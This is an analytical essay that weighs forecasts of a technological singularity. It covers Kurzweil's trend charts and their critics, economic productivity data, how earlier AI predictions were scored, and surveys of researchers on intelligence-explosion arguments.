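Kurzweil argues that technological growth can continue because new technologies replace older ones. He grants that rabbits in a new habitat eventually run out of food, but thinks technology draws on knowledge and ingenuity, which are much harder to exhaust. By 2001, one computing technology had replaced another four times.

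Four handovers from one technology to the next are a respectable record, but he took them from the industry where such handovers worked best. Airliners became faster until the late 1950s, when jets reached about 900 kilometres an hour. The supersonic Concorde looked like the next technology in the chain, but it entered service in 1976 and was retired in 2003, and passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1960. The curve continues only if somebody finds a new technology that works and that customers will pay for.

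### Great events on a logarithmic chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers events from early life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had hand-picked the events on the chart, which counts the arrival of mammals, primates and humans as separate advances. Myers argued that the ancestry of the cow could be divided in a similar way, so for the first few billion years cows would show the same progress toward a singularity as humans.

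Kurzweil replies to the charge of cherry-picking that he also plotted events from 15 independent lists, and that they fall near the same line. This makes it unlikely that he rigged the result, but it does not answer Myers's objection. The people who wrote the lists were all asking how the world came to produce modern humans, so they chose finer steps as they approached the present. The lists are also less independent than they sound. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains that Kurzweil's charts used data from Modis's own study, for which Modis had gathered thirteen sources, including a list he had helped to write.

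In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that a chart of this kind points to "now" whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown the singularity arriving that year. Modis's dates make it possible to check this claim.

| Milestone | Years until the next one | As a share of the time left until 2000 | As a share of the time left until 1800 |
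|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8,200 | 43% | 43% |
| First cities | 6,093 | 55% | 56% |
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Greek city-states, Buddha | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Fall of Rome, the number zero | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing press | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 55% | not yet known |

Measured back from 2000, each gap between events takes up roughly half of the time remaining until that year. If that pattern continued, the events would crowd together without limit just before 2000. The earlier gaps take up almost the same shares when measured back from 1800, so Franklin's chart would have looked much the same and pointed to his own time.

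Kelly goes too far when he says that any graph with two logarithmic axes appears to point to a singularity. Events that occurred once per century would produce a level line. The gaps in Modis's list do shrink, from 8,200 years to a few decades. The list may therefore be evidence of past acceleration, but the chart can't show when that acceleration will end.

The journalist Kevin Drum made the same point in *The Singularity* (2005). He agreed with Kurzweil about AI but noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. When Drum extended the line to 2005, it implied that world-changing inventions were arriving about a week apart.

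Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid". In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he wrote that a line cannot validly be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the charts show only that acceleration has happened. He would extend a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone. He is right about the mathematics, but this means that his "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot be used to predict when the singularity will happen. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he also conceded that the rate of such fundamental shifts is harder to measure than the price of computing.

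Some people who expect superhuman AI never relied on these curves. One of them complained in 2008, in the comments under Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, that critics kept attributing Kurzweil's personal views to everybody. He thought Kurzweil went "way beyond what's defensible" in a few areas, and listed "Moore's law determinism" first. Good's argument about machines that design machines doesn't depend on long-run historical curves.

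### Fitting the end date

One way to avoid Kelly's objection is to estimate the end date from the data. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev did this by fitting a very simple hyperbolic formula to Kurzweil's events. The formula fitted extremely well, and its value became infinite around 2029.

This method is better because the formula could have given another year, though only within a limited range. When each gap between events takes up about half of the remaining time, the time from the last event to the end is always about as long as the last gap. A list that ends with short gaps in the late twentieth century will therefore produce a date in the early twenty-first.

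A close fit also does not mean the growth will continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic formula to the previous two thousand years of world population. The formula reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* accepts that change on Earth has accelerated hyperbolically, but cites population as the reason not to expect the trend to continue.

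The acceleration may not be real. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will become more crowded towards the present. Modis raised this possibility in his chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, over what he describes as the editor's vehement objections. Someone had told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He later decided that the greatest milestones would be remembered. That seems reasonable for agriculture and the printing press, but nobody can yet know whether it is true of anything from the past thirty years, the period where the curves matter most.

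### Five missing milestones

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the data Kurzweil used. He assumed that all 28 of his milestones were equally important, and he defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means a bigger jump in complexity. Exponential and logistic curves fitted these jumps about equally well, except that the exponential curve overestimated the most recent one.

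The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next two around 2033 and 2078. Modis looked for anything comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy and found none.

This is a proper test with dates, which few people on either side have attempted. But it is unclear what counts as a milestone. A defender of Kurzweil could propose the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing, deep learning, reusable rockets and mRNA vaccines. Modis would presumably answer that these are too small, but he gives no rule for deciding. His list also treats modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as a single milestone around 1900, so the five recent developments might likewise count as only one.

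Modis himself later revised the count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adding AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dating it to 2023. That is ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted and fourteen years later than the first date on the exponential curve. The logistic curve was slightly closer, but neither was accurate. For the study, Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. A few scientists suggested additions, and ChatGPT supplied 25 milestones, which he checked and edited. The new curve puts the next milestone at about 2050 and the peak of complexity at about the present.

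Modis supports the idea of a peak in complexity with an example from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the pattern becomes more complicated and then simple again. But the coffee is a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the example gives no reason to expect the fall this century. Modis also observes that the peak coincides with the lifetimes of the baby boomers. Critics distrusted Kurzweil's dates because they fell conveniently within his own lifetime, and they might distrust Modis's curve for a similar reason, since it places the most complex moment in human history in the present.

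Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, put the peak much earlier. In 2005 he counted the innovations in a published history of science and technology, divided each decade's total by the world's population, and found that the rate had been highest in 1873. But a singularity depends on total innovation, which could have risen while the rate per person fell, because the population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Researchers have used lists of events to argue that progress is accelerating, that it is peaking now, and that it peaked in the 19th century, so these lists are weak evidence for a forecast.

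### A grandmother's lifetime

In his article for the 2008 special report, Nordmann denied that progress has sped up at all. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics, as well as an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialized countries. For his own lifetime, Nordmann, who was born in 1956, could list the growth of computing, the contraceptive pill and men on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

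Kurzweil, however, wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If that is true, the 1990s alone brought more than five times as much progress as the grandmother's whole life. But most people who had to give up the inventions of one period or the other would give up those of the 1990s and keep antibiotics and electricity.

Nordmann's list is selective too. One reader of the online version in *IEEE Spectrum* replied that he had started with the same impression, then listed what had changed since about 1957. His list ran to dozens of items, including microprocessors, cash machines, MRI scanners, satellite navigation and container shipping. Nordmann was also wrong to say that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated". Between 1970 and 2008, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States fell by more than half.

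The uneven pace of progress is a good argument against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which is supposed to cover technology as a whole. Information technology has improved enormously since the 1960s, while transport, energy and housing have changed much less. If only information technology is accelerating, the law applies only to computing.

### Borrowing Moore's law for other fields

According to Nordmann, Moore's law was so accurate partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Enthusiasts then applied the curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain science, where no industry had made such a plan. For example, when new chips could take many more measurements from one drop of blood, people predicted a Moore's law for medical diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more measurements than they could use and lacked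 the biological knowledge to interpret them.

His other example is easier to check. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Some enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such links would be as fast as speech. But a twentyfold gain every four years would have reached that speed, about 150 words a minute, by around 2013, and some 200 times that speed by 2020.

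In 2021 a team at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could produce 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, by imagining handwriting. In 2023 implants that decode attempted speech reached 62 words a minute at Stanford and 78 at the University of California, San Francisco, with about one word in four wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% accuracy in 2024, but at roughly 32 words a minute. Apart from tests with small sets of stock phrases, the best-known results up to 2025 were at most about half as fast as ordinary speech.

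Nordmann was therefore right that the forecast for 2020 was foolish. But going from five letters to 78 words is roughly an eightyfold improvement in 17 years, and his explanation of the obstacle proved less accurate. He thought that sending bits required too much concentration, and that making it easier would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Engineers avoided this problem by recording the signals that would normally move the mouth and tongue, and training software to turn them into words. Their method can't run faster than a person can try to speak, so it doesn't support the suggestion, in a 2002 report by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, that brain links could replace speech when speed mattered.

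### What the economy shows

If technology as a whole were accelerating, economic growth should accelerate too. Nordmann says believers in the singularity rely on a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity. The curve is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He credits capitalism with the rise and warns against equating economic growth with technical progress.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for the 2008 report, sees the same history as a sign that another jump may come. He estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The last jump made growth 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three months, and one as large as the change from hunting to farming would make it double about every three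 weeks. Hanson gave a range for the new doubling time of between one week and three months, and he considered machine intelligence the most likely cause.

In Hanson's account, growth is steady within each era and then jumps, whereas Kurzweil's curve rises smoothly. A jump could therefore come with little warning, and several decades of ordinary growth would not count for or against his account. But Hanson has only two earlier jumps to generalize from, his figures for prehistory rest on rough estimates of population, and the pattern does not show when the next jump would come. Anyone who expects another jump therefore has to argue from what machines could do.

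More recent data show steady growth or a slowdown. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, cars and computers. Economists treat the part of growth that extra labour and capital can't explain as a rough measure of innovation. The economist Robert Gordon found that in the US it averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1% during the Internet boom and 0.4% between 2004 and 2014. Gordon sees no sign of an approaching singularity in these numbers, which also fit well with Nordmann's story about his grandmother.

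The statistics miss a good deal of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps, but probably not enough to explain the slowdown. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson found that published estimates of what these services are worth fell far short of the output lost to the slowdown. The slowdown had also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no smaller where people used less information technology.

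Computing became thousands of times cheaper while productivity growth slowed. In a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, Nordhaus examined when cheap computing would make the whole economy accelerate. He concluded that it depends on how easily computers can replace the other inputs to production. If they can do so easily, businesses shift more and more of their work to computers, and economic growth rises towards the growth rate of computing. If they can't, whatever remains slow and expensive holds the economy back.

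Nordhaus derived several tests from this, and most gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for instance, was not rising. Some tests did suggest acceleration, such as the rising share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but the change was so slow that a singularity would still be many decades away.

His data come from before companies began to use large language models, when computers stored and calculated a great deal but did little of the work of researchers. The data are good evidence that cheaper computing is not enough to bring about a singularity, but they have much less bearing on what would happen if machines could do research.

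## How past predictions turned out

Forecasters have published dates for human-level and superhuman machines since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. These are the best-known dates from four people who predicted a singularity or the machines that would cause it.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | End of 2000 | Failed |
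| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the brain's processing power | 2010 | Correct by his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed, unless "means" covers hardware alone |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | End of 2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
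| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's prediction is the clearest failure. If by "more probable than not" he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, close to the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. If he meant 90%, it is 0.81. Someone who had been certain would have scored 1, the worst possible.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed in 2010. The fastest ones passed it in 2002. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 2,000 times higher, and supercomputers reached that level in 2013, three years after Moravec's date. Human-level AI did not appear in 2002 or 2013.

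Vinge died in 2024, before the end of the period he had predicted. Kurzweil's 2029 date has the best-defined test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to pick out the machine. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on two-hour interviews, which are far more demanding than the five-minute chats in which language models have already fooled most judges.

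One singularity forecast has clearly failed and several have dates that have not yet arrived, so the record is too short to show much about the forecasters. But Kurzweil also made well over a hundred smaller predictions whose dates have passed.

### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil often cites his own record. He told Fortune (2017) that in the late 1990s he had made 147 predictions about 2009, and that 86% were correct and 78% were correct "exactly to the year". The one miss he named was self-driving cars. The figures come from his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Luu, who has graded the records of several futurists, quotes its breakdown of 115 correct predictions and 12 more that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

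Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had other people assess the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers. One judged all 172 and the rest judged at least ten each, in a random order, which produced 531 judgements. A second group judged the statements on a volunteering website, without the random order. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and 34 raters made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements.

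| Assessment | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 86% | – | 14% |
| Nine raters on 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Second group on 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 raters on 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Raters judged 52% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 plainly false and 12% plainly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. One prediction was that routine phone calls would include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The raters agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they judged false.

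Vague wording explains much of the gap between 86% and 42% for the same year. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science writer John Rennie found the predictions hard to score for this reason. If Kurzweil wrote that people "typically" use some device, a generous judge would accept that many people own one, while a strict judge would want to see one on nearly everybody. Kurzweil seems to have judged his own work generously. He even wrote in his review that the predictions he counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

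Armstrong dealt with vagueness by giving his raters a five-point scale with "cannot decide" in the middle. He also allowed two years' grace, so a prediction for 2009 counted as true if it came true by 2011. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he instructed raters to mark a prediction false if its details were wrong. For example, a forecast of a terrorist attack with an exact death toll would be false if the toll was different. He also told them not to penalize triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

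The last rule helped Kurzweil, and so did the way Armstrong divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong split this into two predictions, and one rater marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got a point for predicting that local roads would stay as they were, which he would not have got if the sentence had counted as one prediction.

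Other features of the method may have lowered his score. A volunteer who has not heard of a new product will mark a correct prediction about it as false. And if three predictions depend on a fourth, one mistake makes all four count as false. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, but it is hard to believe they account for a difference of 44 percentage points, especially since the second group judged him even more harshly.

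In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance. When readers asked what accuracy chance would give, he had no firm answer, because there is no list of possible futures to draw from at random. One reader suggested asking non-experts now which of a futurist's new predictions they believe, then comparing their record with the futurist's ten years later. That would be a better baseline than chance, because anyone can get some predictions right, such as that most roads will stay the same.

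### Why hits on computing prove little

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate when he extended trends in computing. In 1999 he predicted that personal computers would mostly lose their moving parts, and that volunteers would pool their idle machines over the Internet into virtual supercomputers. Armstrong took results like these as support for Kurzweil's model of steady exponential progress in computer technology. That inference is reasonable, but the model is only one part of the case for a singularity.

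A successful prediction supports one theory over another only if the other theory made the success less likely. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a singularity by 2045 at one to four. Few doubters expected computing to stall, so suppose also that believers and doubters would both have given a 90% chance that computers would be much cheaper by 2009. The success of that prediction leaves the odds at one to four. If believers had given a 90% chance to something that doubters gave only 30%, its success would have tripled the odds, to three to four.

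Predicting intelligence is also different from predicting computing power. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by grind from progress by insight. Grind is the routine work of thousands of engineers, which people can predict quite well because it produces a fairly steady trend. Insight is harder to predict. For example, nobody can say when a mathematician will find the idea that proves the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power assumes that only grind is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for this assumption.

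In the 2020s this assumption proved closer to right than many critics expected, since much of the progress in AI came from training larger networks with more computing power. Kurzweil deserves some credit for that. In 1999 most of his critics thought his date of 2029 for human-level AI was far too early, but in 2026 many serious forecasters consider it possible. This counts for more than his success in predicting computer hardware, because it concerns intelligence itself and his critics expected something different.

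Kurzweil's record on how people would use technology is much worse. Most of his predictions about virtual reality failed, and a reader of Armstrong's results thought he consistently overestimated change in hardware and biology but did better on software. The merger with machines that he predicts for 2045 depends on biology and on what people choose to do with their bodies, the areas where his record gives the least reason for confidence.

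Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42% for his ten-year predictions to 24% for his twenty-year ones, which also suggests caution about a forty-year prediction. Some of Armstrong's readers wondered whether Kurzweil gets the events right and the timing wrong. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it would arrive in 2059, sixty years after his 1999 prediction instead of thirty. Two data points are too few to distinguish these ideas from the simpler one that distant predictions fail more often.

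### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also studied AI forecasters as a group. They used 257 predictions, going back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years between forecasters. But Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster when they counted how many years ahead each forecaster expected AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

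A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important, but distant enough that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering of predictions around that distance weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. The clustering is also weak evidence that any given forecast is wrong. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AI was twenty years away was wrong, but that doesn't refute someone else's 2010 prediction of AI in 2030.

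Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and other writers often repeated this finding. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups.

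| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, which is unsurprising, since people who think it is a century away rarely devote their careers to it. Other AI researchers knew as much about the technology and were less optimistic. The groups are very small, and the numbers do not show which group was more accurate. But the preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead remains after the correction in every group except the last.

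In 2007, Kevin Kelly proposed a more personal explanation, that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, whose work had influenced him. Zorpette's 2008 complaint about Kurzweil's convenient schedule was a version of the same idea.

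Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions whose makers' life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some would do so by chance, because a middle-aged person who says "twenty-five years" will often land near that point. The data therefore don't support the law in its strict form. The looser claim that people favour dates they can hope to live to see would need a different test, because it also covers a 35-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are 55.

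One of Kurzweil's dates, 2029, fits the strict law. He was 51 when he published the 1999 book, and an American man of that age could expect to live into his late seventies. He will be 81 in 2029. He predicts the singularity itself for 2045, when he would be 97, so he could expect to see it only if his forecasts about medicine also come true.

### Forecasts scored since 2025

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI predictions to be poor because the people making them get almost no feedback. Experts tend to do well on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. Some forecasters have since tried to get that feedback by making many predictions that can be checked within months.

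The most detailed attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over all the programming at a leading company and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though each of them thought AGI was somewhat more likely than not to take longer.

In February 2026, two co-writers of the AI 2027 scenario graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. Some quantities were slightly ahead, such as OpenAI's annualized revenue, which reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Others lagged well behind. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software, rising from 72% to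 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario has that year starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33, and dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that, based on newer data, the pace was about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

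These are self-assessments, like Kurzweil's, but they are easier to trust because the graders published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, and the result was unflattering to them. The 65% figure still depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median was 84%.

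More of the scenario's markers can be checked at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, lists a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. It also lists AI systems that succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that would take a person about three working weeks.

In November 2026 the forecasters decided they had become too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which would put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up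 that large by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

That "if" matters because outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the original scenario overstates the length of the tasks AI can handle in real work at AI companies by more than a hundredfold. The scenario's figures referred to test problems, and Naam acknowledges that its writers had warned of a gap between tests and real work. His objection therefore weakens the predictions less than it weakens the conclusion that machines that meet them could replace researchers.

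Forecasters without a stake in the scenario have often made the opposite error of underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6% that it would happen by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, gave 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, and the institute said in 2026 that the median expert still seemed to be underestimating it substantially.

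Forecasters with good general records were therefore still wrong, perhaps because they expected the future to resemble the past, which is usually a sound assumption. But forecasters do not always err in the same direction. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, the typical forecast for the end-of-year score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

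In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a set of predictions about AI for the year. By March, she reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026), her estimate of how long a software task AI could complete was already clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

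### How the sceptics did

In 1965, the year of Good's article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the first famous attack on AI forecasts, a RAND Corporation paper called *Alchemy and AI*. *Alchemy and AI* described a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Dreyfus also identified real obstacles that most AI researchers had underrated, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language. He correctly expected the optimism of the time to fade, and over the next two decades his forecast held up far better than theirs.

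Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. Digital computers now play chess better than any human and handle ambiguous language well. He was right that building intelligent machines would be difficult, but wrong about the limit. Sceptics who cite only what he got right are being selective, as Kurzweil is when he claims that 86% of his own predictions were correct.

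In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter wrongly guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a machine would need general intelligence to do that, and might then get bored with chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

Steven Pinker dismissed the singularity in 2008 but gave no dates, so his view can't be scored as a prediction. He was more specific in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he predicted that intelligent machines would threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. Thirty-two years later, gardeners and cooks are still secure, receptionists less so, and AI has advanced much faster at desk work than at manual work. Few predictions by believers in the singularity from the same period have held up as well.

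In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. That forecast cannot be confirmed before 2100. Their main reason was a "complexity brake" that slows progress in understanding the mind. This reasoning has held up poorly, because engineers built capable AI without that understanding. The Bringsjords' remark about toddlers and talking machines, also from 2011, held true for little more than a decade.

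On 1 January 2018 the sceptic Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has marked them every year since. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. Brooks (2023) counted 14 predictions that had proved entirely accurate.

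Brooks meets most of the standards that singularity forecasters usually fail to meet, but he too made some easy predictions. A prediction that an invention will arrive "no earlier than 2022" comes true if it doesn't arrive within four years, and most proposed inventions don't. His bolder forecasts have much later dates, such as his prediction that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not arrive before 2048.

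In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that no AI system would manage three out of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks include working as a competent cook in any kitchen and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but the prediction can still be checked in 2029, when Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is also due to be settled.

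## What experts and forecasters now expect

Armstrong and Sotala mostly studied predictions that people had chosen to publish. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date, and who can be more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. No such machine had appeared by 2022, 50 years after the poll.

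### The question about Good's mechanism

AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, asks both when machines will match people and what would happen next. Most other surveys cover only the first question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the group's first survey, from 2016. The researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings for machine learning. Of the 352 who replied (21%), 232 answered a question about the intelligence explosion.

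Respondents said how likely a quantified version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct". In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| Answer | Stated probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
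| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the 232 people surveyed thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being correct, and half thought it unlikely. Taking the midpoint of each answer's range gives an average probability of about 43%. Sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, so the survey can't show which view is more common.

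AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of "about even" both times. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and researchers moved their date for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their median answer on the explosion argument stayed in the same range. This is reasonable, because a better chatbot is some evidence about when machines will be able to do research but little evidence about how much faster research would then go. The "about even" range also spans 20 percentage points, so a modest change of opinion might not show.

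The researchers were more doubtful when AI Impacts asked what they expected to happen. In 2023 they gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and a median 80% chance that it would within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The shorter deadline explains part of the difference. The word "could" may explain more, since someone can agree that a loop could make progress ten times faster without expecting it to. So the typical researcher takes Good's mechanism seriously but doesn't expect it to work as fast as many singularity forecasts require.

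*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but their predictions diverged after that point, which is where Good's loop would begin. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

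A more recent poll is even weaker evidence. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. But the poll's definition covered any system that helps create a better version of itself that can continue the process with less human intervention, and respondents had to judge how much less was enough. About six respondents also said that superintelligence already existed, which suggests that some read the definitions very loosely.

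### The latest dates

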